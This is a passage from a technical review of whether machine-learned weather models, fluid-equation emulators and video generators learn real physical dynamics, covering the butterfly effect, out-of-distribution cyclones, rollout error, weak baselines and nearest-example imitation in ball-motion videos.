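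Selz and Craig suspect that the training data cause this fault. An analysis differs from the true atmosphere by about a thousand times the size of the disturbances they used, so the data contain no examples of such small errors growing. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, instead attribute the fault to small, fast processes missing from the training data. They found it even in networks trained on output from a simulated atmosphere, which contains no observation errors.

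To test this, they used the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations in which 8 slow variables stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. All the networks had the same design and squared-error loss. When the training data contained only the slow variables at long time intervals, the forecasts were accurate but lacked the butterfly effect. When the data contained all variables at the simulator's own time step, small errors grew rapidly, but the forecast error for the slow variables was about seven times as large. Leaving out the fast variables apparently lets a network learn their average effect without their rapid error growth.

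Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather. Its 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. When the 1-hour network was run continuously, small errors grew faster, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with Lorenz 96, because the 1-hour network runs 24 times as often and its own errors accumulate at each step. The early error growth in the 1-hour network was also not reliably concentrated in rainy areas.

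They also trained networks to predict the past. A physics-based model run backward fails quickly because reversing friction and mixing amplifies every small error. A network trained on ERA5 nevertheless predicted backward with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days forward. Taken alone, this suggests that the network had not learned the one-way character of the dynamics. But on the complete Lorenz 96 data, the same kind of network also broke down when it predicted backward, so networks could learn this character from prediction alone if the data contained enough detail.

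The missing butterfly effect seems to do little harm in everyday forecasts. Selz and Craig estimate that the effect dominates only when the starting uncertainty falls to about a tenth of its present level. Its absence matters when scientists use a learned model to study the atmosphere itself. By Selz and Craig's measure, simulations with ICON, a physics-based model, indicated a predictability limit of about 12 to 13 days, while simulations with several learned models indicated no limit.

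### Withholding the strongest storms

Another test of learned dynamics is whether a model can predict a storm stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet, an early weather model with public training code, on several versions of ERA5. One version excluded every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones and a quarter of the data. A control version excluded the same number of other samples, chosen at random, and kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

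The networks trained on all data and the control networks predicted the intensification fairly well, though somewhat too weakly. Forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones barely went below 980 hPa, while the real storms were below 970 hPa in ERA5. If the starting state already contained a storm deeper than 988 hPa, these networks predicted that it would weaken. They forecast storm tracks, global weather and weaker cyclones about as well as the other networks did, so the usual scores did not reveal the problem.

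Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin at a time. Networks trained without strong storms in the western Pacific still predicted strong intensification there, apparently by using what they learned from storms elsewhere. For 3 of the 13 Pacific test storms, these networks did about as well as networks trained on all data. The same transfer worked for the North Atlantic. The networks did not tie strong storms to particular places, although they could have, because inputs such as the land surface indirectly reveal the location.

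The reduced training data still contained many winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help FourCastNet forecast strong tropical cyclones. Winter storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts instead of condensing water vapor, and their winds are distributed differently. FourCastNet had therefore learned part of the dynamics of tropical cyclones, which carried over from one ocean to another but not to storms stronger than those in its training data.

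In a real cyclone, the inward pressure force balances the outward forces on the circling air. In the forecasts, this balance failed within about 200 km of the center, both in networks that predicted the intensification well and in those that did not. Smoothing should cause some imbalance, because the balance depends on the square of the wind speed, so an average of balanced storms does not satisfy it exactly. Sun and colleagues doubt that enforcing the balance would make unseen storms predictable.

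FourCastNet is an old model, and cyclones are only one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to fail to extrapolate too, because these learn in a similar way, but they did not test any. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026) follows up on the more hopeful result by examining Dubai's 2024 rainfall, which was unprecedented for the region but resembled events elsewhere.

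### Training on probabilistic scores

Newer models avoid much of the smoothing by producing many different forecasts. Some train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole ensemble with the outcome y:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two forecasts drawn independently from the ensemble. The first term raises the score when forecasts are far from the outcome, and the second lowers it when forecasts differ from each other; lower scores are better. Suppose the wind at a harbor will be 10 or 30 m/s with equal chance, depending on whether a storm hits. A single forecast of 20 m/s scores 10. An ensemble with half its members at 10 and half at 30 has an average distance of 10 from the outcome and an average distance of 10 between members, so it scores 10 − 5 = 5 without any member showing a half-strength storm.

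A score calculated separately at each location does not measure whether neighboring winds in the same forecast are consistent with each other. FourCastNet 3 therefore also applies the CRPS to waves of different lengths. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, instead uses diffusion, which turns random noise into one possible future at a time.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four probabilistic models on a five-day forecast from June 2021. FourCastNet 3, GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS all had realistic energy in small-scale winds. NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a conventional solver for large-scale flow with a network for smaller processes, had too little energy beyond about wavenumber 70. Its developers had left wavenumbers beyond 80 out of the spectral part of the loss. The ensemble spread in large weather systems grew realistically in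 all four models.

Although the spectra were realistic, the changes in energy were not. In the physics-based ensemble, small-scale energy declined during the forecast, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a transfer to larger scales. Small-scale energy increased in GenCast and AIFS-ENS and showed no clear trend in FourCastNet 3. Only the hybrid NeuralGCM-ENS showed a similar decline to the physics-based model, though the details were wrong. GenCast and AIFS-ENS start from noise that is unrelated from one point to the next, which may add small-scale energy at each step. The evidence is indirect, consisting of changes in the spectrum from a single starting date.

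GenCast also failed Selz and Craig's butterfly test in 2026, although its winds were sharper than those of the other learned models. Probabilistic training largely fixed the blur, but a correct spectrum does not prove that a network has learned how energy and errors move between scales.

### Record heat and cyclones in current models

The change in training also affects how researchers should judge forecasts of extremes. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that learned models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, especially for heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that such comparisons mostly compare learned models trained on squared error with a single high-resolution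 run of the IFS. A network that correctly predicts the mean will usually forecast too low a value on days that turn out to break a record. A single physics-based run sometimes reaches the record, and a test restricted to record days does not count its false alarms.

Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensemble forecasts of near-surface land temperatures in 2022. WeatherGen is the operational version of GenCast, and WeatherNext 2 is a newer Google model trained on the CRPS. The table also includes the IFS after a standard statistical correction. The study counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that location, month and hour. The Brier score in the first row is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 otherwise.

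| | IFS | Corrected IFS | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over the IFS, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Observed records divided by predicted records, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.97 |

The correction removed most of the IFS's missed records, which means many of the misses came from a bias that simple statistics can fix. But the corrected IFS predicted too many records, and both learned models had better Brier scores.

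These results depend partly on using ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth. That analysis contained 795,818 local records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the IFS had better Brier scores for records than the two learned models at midnight UTC, though not at noon. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. There, WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS by 10 percent at 72 hours and 19 percent at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7 and 16 percent. This is good evidence that learned models can now predict record heat better than the physics-based ensemble of 2022, though it covers only one year and one variable.

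The results of Wessel and colleagues do not conflict with FourCastNet's failure on cyclones withheld from training. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be common in Madrid, and a network can learn from the warmer place. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out problems with extrapolation.

Current models also do well on cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on global analyses and a database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 cyclones and finds that two operational learned models outperformed the IFS ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. Such storms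 resemble many in the training data, so these tests do not replace the withholding experiment. Unusual behavior can still reduce accuracy, at least in older models. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns.

### Warmer climates

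A warmer climate moves the whole atmosphere away from the conditions in the training data. Sun and colleagues cite work by Rackow and colleagues in which learned models kept relatively robust short-term skill under climate change. This is evidence that the rules these models learned do not depend closely on past temperatures. But a short-term forecast starts from an atmosphere that is already warm. A climate emulator has to run for years or decades, and to project climate change it must also respond correctly to causes of warming such as greenhouse gases.

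Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that climate emulators can closely reproduce key statistics of the simulations they trained on. They also cite simplified data-driven models that lacked some of the system's variables and failed to reproduce its response to outside forcing. They worry that climate emulators usually train on heavily averaged data, sometimes daily means, which leave out processes that may shape this response. An emulator that cannot extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones also cannot reliably estimate how often the strongest, rarest storms occur, even if it simulates a thousand years.

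## Emulators of fluid and other physical equations

Scientists describe moving air, and many other systems, with partial differential equations. Such an equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes at each point, based on how it varies from that point to its surroundings. One of the simplest is the advection equation,

∂u/∂t + c·∂u/∂x = 0

The advection equation describes a pattern u, such as dye in a canal, that moves at speed c without changing shape. The diffusion equation describes dye that spreads out, and the Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of a fluid.

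A numerical solver divides space into cells and time into short steps. If the dye moves left by a fraction γ of a cell per step, the simplest solver, called the upwind scheme, computes

new u(i) = (1 − γ)·u(i) + γ·u(i+1)

Each cell keeps part of its dye and receives the rest from its right-hand neighbor. The scheme fails if γ exceeds 1, because the dye would have to come from more than one cell away. Fine grids therefore need short time steps. A solver used in *Predicting Change, Not States* (Zhou and Barati Farimani, 2024) takes 500,000 steps to simulate 50 seconds of a two-dimensional flow. An emulator learns from the solver's output to take much longer steps, in this case 1,250 times as long.

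### Why training overlooks small waves

Suppose a flow consists of one large wave and a ripple with 1 percent of its amplitude. Squared error scales with the square of the amplitude, so a network that leaves out the ripple adds an error of only 0.01 percent of the large wave's squared amplitude. But if the dynamics double the error's amplitude at every step, it reaches 64 percent of the large wave's amplitude after six steps and 128 percent after seven.

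Short waves also affect long ones. Many fluid equations contain the term u·∂u/∂x, which multiplies waves together. The product of a wave with 40 periods and one with 41 contains a wave with 81 periods and another with one. An error in the two short waves can therefore cause an error in the longest wave.

*PDE-Refiner* (Lippe, Veeling and colleagues, 2023) found this weakness in emulators of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic one-dimensional equation often used as a test case. Most of the motion is in waves with 1 to 25 periods across the domain. A U-Net, a convolutional network that works at several resolutions, learned these waves well when trained on squared error but neglected the weaker ones. Its rollouts stayed closely correlated with the true solution for about 75 seconds, or 94 steps.

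PDE-Refiner improves each prediction in several passes. The network first predicts the next state as usual. The program then adds random noise of strength σ to the prediction, and the network estimates the noise from the noisy state and the previous state. Subtracting the estimate gives a refined prediction. The noise becomes weaker with each pass.

If the network's estimate of the noise is off by δ, the refined state is off by σδ, but the loss is δ². The loss therefore weights an error in the state 1/σ² times as heavily as ordinary squared error would. In the last pass, σ² is 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the factor is five million. The large waves remain clearly visible through such weak noise, so they do not dominate the loss.

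| Change to the U-Net | Accurate rollout |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4 s |
| Two past states as input instead of one | 61.7 s |
| Four times as many parameters | 79.7 s |
| Loss that weights all wavelengths equally | 71.4 s |
| Second network that predicts the first one's errors | 75.7 s |
| PDE-Refiner, one refinement pass | 89.8 s |
| PDE-Refiner, three refinement passes | 97.5 s |

The simpler remedies failed. Weighting all wavelengths equally made the network less accurate on the large waves. The error-predicting network overfitted because the large waves also dominated the errors it had to learn. Adding a second past state improved the next-step prediction but made rollouts lose accuracy sooner. The change between two past states closely resembles the next change, so the network can predict the next step well by repeating the past change, much as some driving planners extend the car's past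 motion.

Lippe and colleagues also varied the grid resolution. With 32 points, which cannot represent the short waves, PDE-Refiner was no better than the ordinary U-Net. Its advantage grew as the grid became finer, while the ordinary U-Net barely improved. This is good evidence that PDE-Refiner's improvement came from the short waves.

Later results with PDE-Refiner are mixed. *On conditional diffusion models for PDE simulations* (2024) reports that PDE-Refiner captured short waves better than the other methods early in a rollout but made them much too strong later. In tests by Zhou and Barati Farimani, refinement cut a U-Net's error on the two-dimensional Burgers equation, a simplified model of fluid motion, from 0.666 to 0.217, but nearly doubled its error on advection, from 0.044 to 0.082. *PDESpectralRefiner* (2025) addresses a different fault, in which refinement makes waves of all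 lengths too weak in complicated flows. It adjusts refinement separately for each range of wavelengths.

An emulator's error over a rollout depends on both the error it adds at each step and the rate at which it amplifies errors already in its input. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (2026) separates the two. If each step adds an error b and multiplies the existing error by λ, the total after t steps is b(λᵗ − 1)/(λ − 1). For example, one emulator might have b = 0.001 and λ = 1.2, and another b = 0.005 and λ = 1.05. The first has the smaller error after ten steps (0.026 versus 0.063) but the larger error after 30 (1.18 versus 0.33).

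For a chaotic equation, λ cannot stay at or below 1, because the true dynamics also amplify small differences. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) concludes that the rollout error will eventually pass any threshold, however well the network is trained. It also finds that errors grow faster than the equation's sensitivity to small differences explains, so part of the growth comes from the model or its grid.

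### Short time steps and predicting the change

The persistence baseline, which copies the last state, has low error when a solver's output is saved at short intervals. In Zhou and Barati Farimani's advection data, even the fastest and shortest wave moves so little per step that copying gives an error of 4.7 percent of its amplitude, or 0.2 percent in squared error. A model can therefore learn a variation of copying during training. Such variations predict nearly correct states but imply very different rates of change.

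Zhou and Barati Farimani therefore trained networks to output the rate of change, ∂u/∂t. A standard numerical routine multiplies this rate by the time step and adds the result to the current state. A network that always outputs zero still copies the current state, but its error on the new target is 100 percent.

They compared the two targets for a U-Net and for a Fourier neural operator (FNO), a network that directly transforms the long waves in its input. The forward Euler routine uses one estimate of the rate per step, while the Runge–Kutta routine combines four. The table gives the relative error over the rollout for the first two equations and, for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, the number of steps before the correlation with the true solution falls below 0.8.

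| Network and target | Advection error | Navier–Stokes error | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNO, next state | 0.498 | 0.715 | 140 |
| FNO, rate with forward Euler | 0.048 | 0.159 | 79 |
| FNO, rate with Runge–Kutta | 0.033 | 0.100 | 198 |
| U-Net, next state | 0.044 | 0.099 | 154 |
| U-Net, rate with forward Euler | 0.032 | 0.093 | 77 |
| U-Net, rate with Runge–Kutta | 0.010 | 0.049 | 175 |

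The new target helped most where the old one had failed badly, but on the chaotic equation it made the rollouts worse unless it was paired with a good numerical routine. The Runge–Kutta routine runs the network four times per step. Another routine, which reuses earlier estimates, was almost as accurate on advection and Navier–Stokes without extra computation.

The advantage reverses at long time steps, because the present rate of change predicts a distant state poorly. A network that predicts the next state then needs fewer steps and accumulates less error. Predicting the change also doesn't solve the problem of small waves. Lippe and colleagues' networks predicted the difference between states, and the large waves dominate that difference too.

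### An emulator with two weights

Koehler, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *APEBench*, a set of tests covering 46 equations, include an emulator small enough to understand completely. It has the same form as the upwind scheme, but training chooses its two weights:

new u(i) = θ₀·u(i) + θ₁·u(i+1)

The training data come from the exact solution of the advection equation. The learned weights differ from the upwind weights, 1 − γ and γ.

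In a simplified case, the dye moves half a cell per step and the training data contain only waves eight cells long. The upwind weights are both 0.5, and they shrink these waves by 7.6 percent per step, although the true waves keep their height. If both weights are 0.541, the emulator reproduces every training wave exactly for any number of steps, so the training loss is zero. But these weights add up to 1.082, so the emulator does not conserve dye. In a canal with evenly mixed dye, the amount of dye grows by 8 percent per step and more than doubles in ten steps.

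Koehler and colleagues trained their emulator on data containing a mixture of waves, so its weights are a compromise among them. After training on single steps, the emulator had a lower error than the upwind scheme for the first 13 steps of a rollout, but later diverged. They then trained it on rollouts, comparing every predicted state in a sequence with the true one. A wave that grows slightly at each step produces a large error over a long sequence, so this training favors weights that keep rollouts stable. After training on 20-step rollouts, the emulator still had a lower error than the upwind scheme after 30 steps, though its first-step error was 11 percent higher than with single-step training.

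Training on longer rollouts of the same equation also moved the network's weights closer to those of the upwind scheme, a proper numerical method. The distance between the learned weights and the upwind weights was 0.034 after one-step training, 0.024 with 10 steps and 0.01 with 50. Longer rollouts could not have helped in the simplified case, because advection never turns one wave into another, so a rollout that starts with eight-cell waves never contains evenly mixed dye.

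Koehler and colleagues saw a similar effect in a much larger network. When the pattern moved many cells per step, a residual network trained on single steps failed even though its receptive field was wide enough to include the right values. Training on rollouts greatly improved its performance.

### Emulators that surpass their training solver

The two-weight emulator learned from exact data. In *Neural Emulator Superiority*, Koehler and Thuerey (2025) instead trained emulators on the output of inaccurate solvers, then compared the emulators and the solvers with a more accurate reference. They divided the emulator's error by the training solver's error, so a ratio below 1 means the emulator is more accurate than the solver it learned from.

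For simple equations, they prove that this can happen on the very first step. A diffusion example from Felix Koehler's doctoral thesis, published under the German spelling of his name, shows how. Diffusion shrinks each wave by a fixed factor per step, and short waves shrink fastest. Köhler (2026), in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, trains an emulator with one adjustable number, θ:

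new u(i) = u(i) + (θ/2)·(u(i−1) − 2u(i) + u(i+1))

The true strength of diffusion corresponds to θ = 0.5. The training solver uses a different formula, which shrinks short waves too little. The emulator is trained only on waves about 6.7 cells long, and fitting it to the solver's output gives θ = 0.415. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies a wave's height in one step.

| Wavelength | Exact solution | Training solver | Emulator |
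|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cells | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.980 |
| 6.7 cells (training data) | 0.801 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| 4 cells | 0.540 | 0.667 | 0.585 |
| 2 cells | 0.085 | 0.500 | 0.171 |

On short waves that were not in its training data, the emulator is much more accurate than the solver that generated the data. But it has not learned better physics, since its estimate of the diffusion strength is 17 percent too low. It reproduces the solver's error on the training waves, and the form of equation the researcher chose happens to be more accurate than the solver's at shorter wavelengths. For waves 20 cells long, however, the emulator's error is about eight times the solver's.

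Ordinary neural networks can also become more accurate than the solver that produced their training data. On advection, nearly every design Koehler and Thuerey tested did so after some steps, even though the test started from the same kind of states as the training data. The networks were no better on the first step, so the gain came from how their errors accumulated. When the test included waves absent from the training data, only a plain convolutional network, which uses nearby cells, kept the advantage to the same extent as the simple emulators. Transformers and FNOs, which can connect distant points, generalized poorly.

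The strongest evidence that an emulator can learn better physics than its training solver comes from the one-dimensional Burgers equation, in which smooth waves steepen into nearly vertical fronts called shocks. The solver that produced the training data stopped an internal calculation too early, so it moved the shocks at the wrong speed. Koehler and Thuerey trained a U-Net on only the first two states of each simulation, before any shock had formed. In rollouts, the network moved the shocks at nearly the right speed and was more accurate than the solver for a limited time. The solver's fault has less effect on smooth waves, so the network may have learned a mostly correct local rule from them and applied it to the shocks. That would be real generalization, but Koehler and Thuerey offer this kind of explanation as a hypothesis.

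They do not expect emulators to surpass their solvers in general. The effect requires a rather inaccurate solver and depends on the equation, the network, the error measure and the length of the rollout. They suggest searching for starting states that produce it, as other researchers search for images that fool a classifier. They also cite a contrasting study by Mohan and colleagues, in which networks learned the numerical faults in their training data.

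These results make the usual tests harder to interpret. Köhler points out that in the standard setup, the same solver generates the training data, provides the correct answers and serves as the baseline the emulator is compared with. An emulator that avoids the solver's errors therefore scores worse than one that reproduces them, which gets a perfect score.

### Weak baselines

Emulators are useful mainly because they are fast, so most papers compare their running time with a solver's. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews 82 articles that made such a comparison for equations related to fluids. The learned method did better in 76 of them. McGreivy and Hakim judged 60 of these 76 comparisons (79 percent) unfair, 14 fair and 2 doubtful.

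They required that methods be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and that the conventional solver be an efficient one for the problem. Many articles broke the first rule by comparing the learned model's running time with that of the highly accurate solver that had produced its training data. The same solver run on a coarser grid can also be many times faster in such a comparison, because it is less accurate.

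McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers. The conventional solver did better in seven of them. One method that had been reported as 80 times faster than a solver was slightly slower than a better solver. The best-known article in the group, with 941 citations at the time, had reported that an FNO was up to 1,000 times faster on the Navier–Stokes equations. The FNO was only seven times faster than a solver that used a grid of 7 by 7 cells with a curved surface fitted inside each cell. The original solver had used 64 by 64 points, a finer grid than was needed to match the FNO's accuracy, which inflated the reported speedup.

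Researchers also seem to report speed selectively. Of the 76 articles with a favorable result, 80 percent mentioned it in the abstract. For comparison, McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be slower than conventional solvers on these problems. Only 8 percent of those abstracts mentioned relative speed. They consider this evidence of reporting bias but not proof. Their search ended in April 2023 and left out weather and climate models, where some learned models have done well against strong physics-based competitors.

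Zhou and Barati Farimani followed the review's advice and made their solver coarser until its accuracy matched the emulators'. On the Navier–Stokes test, the coarser solver took 2.69 seconds with an error of 0.096, while an FNO took 0.16 seconds with an error of 0.100. But their solver was not well optimized. On Kolmogorov flow, a fluid driven by a fixed wavelike force, an optimized solver produced the reference solution in 0.116 seconds. The fastest emulator with a usable result took 0.152 seconds and had an error of 0.707.

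The same caution applies to PDE-Refiner's speed. On a more turbulent Kolmogorov flow, it generated the test rollouts in 16.5 seconds, while the reference solver took 31 minutes. But the solver used a 2,048 by 2,048 grid and was far more accurate, so the ratio of about 110 is not a fair measure of speed. Lippe and colleagues' accuracy comparison is more informative. PDE-Refiner stayed correlated with the reference for 10.7 seconds of simulated time, compared with 9.7 seconds for an ordinary U-Net and 8.8 seconds for the same type of solver on a 1,024 by 1,024 grid.

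### New parameters and boundaries

An emulator that has learned the equation itself should also work when the fluid is thicker, the flow is faster or the walls are in a different place. Most of the emulators above cannot accept such changes as input. Köhler describes them as working for a single equation, set of parameters, boundary type, grid and time step. Larger multi-physics models receive the parameters as input or infer them from several past states, and some train on many equations at once.

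Lippe and colleagues varied the viscosity, which controls how strongly short waves fade, between 0.5 and 1.5 and gave its value to their networks as an input. PDE-Refiner outperformed the ordinary U-Net over the whole range. At a viscosity of 1, both did about as well as networks trained only on that value. This shows that one network can learn a family of related dynamics. But the test viscosities came from the same range as the training ones, and Lippe and colleagues left extrapolation to later work.

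Some limits on extrapolation follow from a network's design. In Koehler and colleagues' advection tests, a convolutional network whose input covered two cells in each direction failed when the pattern moved 2.5 cells per step. The value needed for the prediction was outside that range, so no training data could have helped. A network of this kind that was trained on slower flows and given the speed as input would necessarily fail in the same way once the flow became fast enough.

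All the APEBench tests use periodic boundaries, where whatever leaves on the right comes back in on the left, as do the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky tests of PDE-Refiner. Low error on a periodic domain is no evidence that an emulator can handle a wall, since none of its training states contained one. The FNO has periodic boundaries built in, because it represents every state as a sum of repeating waves, but researchers do apply it to flows with walls, for instance by adding empty space around the domain.

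## Moving balls: video models that imitate the nearest training example

Unlike emulators, which receive the state of a fluid as numbers, video models have to infer the state from pictures. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compared such models with a known law by training them on videos of simulated balls. The models predicted familiar motion almost perfectly. When a ball moved at an unfamiliar speed, they often changed its motion to resemble a ball's motion in the training videos.

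### One law at a time

The simulated world is a square 10 units wide, and each video has 32 frames, a tenth of a second apart. In each video, a single ball moves sideways at constant speed, two balls of different sizes collide without losing energy, or a ball with some sideways speed falls under gravity. All balls have the same density, so size determines mass. The model receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generates the other 29.

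In the training videos, the balls moved at 1 to 4 units per second and had radii of 0.7 to 1.5 units. Kang and colleagues made sets of 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos for each scene. Their diffusion models had between 22 million and 456 million parameters and worked on video compressed by an autoencoder, a separately trained network.

To score a generated video, a program located each ball by averaging the positions of its colored pixels and calculated its velocity v̂ from the change in position between frames. The error is the average of |v − v̂| over all balls and frames, where v is the simulator's velocity. The simulator's own videos of uniform motion have an error of 0.010, which is the measurement floor. Compressing and restoring these videos with the autoencoder raises the error only to 0.0105, so the autoencoder preserved the motion.

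For uniform motion at familiar speeds and sizes, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model trained on the least data to 0.012 for a model with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos. The larger model had an error of 0.427 on balls whose speed, size or both lay outside the training range. In a picture 128 pixels wide, an error of 0.427 is a drift of more than 5 pixels per second, compared with 0.15 for familiar balls.

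Adding data or using a larger model did not steadily reduce errors outside the training range. A model with 90 million parameters had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as the data grew from 30,000 to 3 million videos. The largest model, which Kang and colleagues tried only on the biggest uniform-motion dataset, did no better. In collisions and falls, too, errors on unfamiliar cases were at least about ten times those on familiar ones.

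The low error on familiar balls is weak evidence that the model learned a law, because a lookup table could match it. Suppose the 30,000 training videos formed an even grid of 173 speeds and 173 radii. A program that replaced each test speed with the nearest grid speed would be wrong by 0.004 on average, less than the measurement error.

The same program would do badly outside the training range. Its average error would be about 1.0 if the unfamiliar speeds were spread evenly over the ranges that Kang and colleagues used (0 to 0.8 and 4.5 to 6). The reported average error of 0.427 also includes balls with a familiar speed and an unfamiliar size, so it does not measure how far the models shifted unfamiliar speeds toward familiar ones.

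### Missing speeds and mirrored videos

Kang and colleagues examined the model's tendency to generate familiar speeds by leaving a gap in the training data. In one set of 200,000 videos, every ball moved either slowly, at 1.0 to 1.25, or fast, at 3.75 to 4.0. When the three given frames showed a ball moving at an intermediate speed, the generated ball tended to slow down or speed up toward one of these ranges. No force acts on the ball in this scene, and no ball changed speed in the training videos.

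A second experiment trained models only on balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 and tested them on balls moving at 1.0 to 2.5. One model was trained only on balls moving right. It kept the slow test balls moving right but made many of them too fast. Another model's training data also included horizontally flipped videos, in which the balls moved left. This model occasionally made a slow ball reverse direction immediately after the three given frames.

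The reversals are strong evidence that the model did not learn a law of constant motion, since no ball in the training videos ever turned around. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model treated mirrored videos as the closest match for slow balls. But a ball moving right at 1.0 is closer in velocity to the slowest right-moving training ball (a difference of 1.5) than to the slowest left-moving one (a difference of 3.5). So the model either measured closeness in some other way or sometimes imitated a more distant example.

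Kang and colleagues also used mirroring by default in training, so it may have contributed to the errors on the slowest balls in the main test. Some of those balls did not move at all, and for a ball at rest, the nearest training speeds are 1 to the right and 1 to the left.

### Which attributes decide the match

When a test object resembles one training example in color and another in shape, a model that imitates training examples can keep only one of the two attributes. To find out which, Kang and colleagues trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it three frames of a red square or a blue ball. In all 1,400 test cases, the model kept the color and changed the shape. Red squares became red balls immediately after the given frames, and blue balls became blue squares.

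They did the same for the other pairs of attributes. After training on small red balls and large blue ones, the model kept the color and changed the size in all 202 test cases. The six comparisons produced a consistent order, with color taking priority over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape. The order stayed the same when Kang and colleagues replaced their autoencoder with the one from CogVideo, another video generator.

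The priorities were much weaker when the training data covered a range of sizes or speeds. The 202 color-size cases used only two radii, 0.7 and 1.4. With continuous values, the model mostly preserved both color and size, and combined size and velocity well except near the extremes. Color still strongly affected predicted speed. After training on slow red balls and fast blue ones, the model made slow blue balls move much faster than they did in the given frames. When all balls were red, the predictions stayed accurate over the same speeds, so the conflict with color had caused the speedup.

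These training sets resemble the one with stars and moons, where an object's position revealed its label. If every red object is round, the rule "red objects are round" fits the videos as well as "objects keep their shape". The experiment shows which of the rules that fit the videos a network learns, as tests of texture bias do for image classifiers. But unlike a classifier, the video model had already received three frames showing a red square and only had to continue them.

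Kang and colleagues suspect that the order reflects how many pixels each change affects. Turning a ball of radius r into the smallest square that contains it adds (4 − π)r², or 0.86r², of colored area at the corners. Changing the ball's color affects its whole area, 3.14r². The model's loss compares compressed video instead of pixels, but the same reasoning may apply.

To test this explanation, Kang and colleagues replaced the red ball and blue square with a red ring and a blue ball. Turning the ring into a red ball means erasing the colored band and filling in the center, which changes many more pixels than adding corners. The model no longer always kept the color and changed the shape. It sometimes turned the red ring into a red ball and sometimes into a blue ring. This supports the pixel explanation, though they did not measure the distances between the compressed videos. It also means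 that the order depends on the particular shapes.

### Filling gaps and recombining parts

The same models predicted many cases missing from their training data. When Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap in training speeds, most balls at the missing speeds kept moving correctly. Putting back part of the missing range also helped, even when the total number of videos stayed the same.

Some of this improvement would occur even if the model only copied the nearest training speed, because its error would then be at most half the width of the gap. That limit is 1.25 for a gap from 1.25 to 3.75, and 0.25 for a gap of width 0.5. Comparing the model with this copying rule would show how much of the improvement came from interpolation.

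The collision results are better evidence. Each collision has two starting speeds, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. Kang and colleagues removed one or more squares of this plane from the training data and tested the model on the missing combinations. If training data surrounded the hole, the error stayed close to the error on familiar collisions. The project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, reports that this held even for a very large hole. Errors were large for points outside the convex hull of the training data, the region a rubber band stretched around the training points would enclose.

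Lying inside this region can't be the whole explanation, because the intermediate speeds in the first experiment also lay between training speeds. Those speeds were missing entirely from the uniform-motion training data, whereas the collision data still included each ball's speed paired with other speeds of its partner, so only the combination was new.

To test new combinations in more complicated scenes, Kang and colleagues used PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Every scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations, or templates. There were 100,000 videos for each training template. Since all objects started at rest, the model received only the first frame. Ten people judged from their first impression whether each generated video obeyed physical laws. The table shows the share they found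 implausible.

| Parameters | Training templates | Familiar templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

A larger model and more templates both helped with new combinations. Kang and colleagues conclude that variety in the training data matters more than volume. The experiment does not fully separate variety from volume, because the number of videos rose tenfold along with the number of templates.

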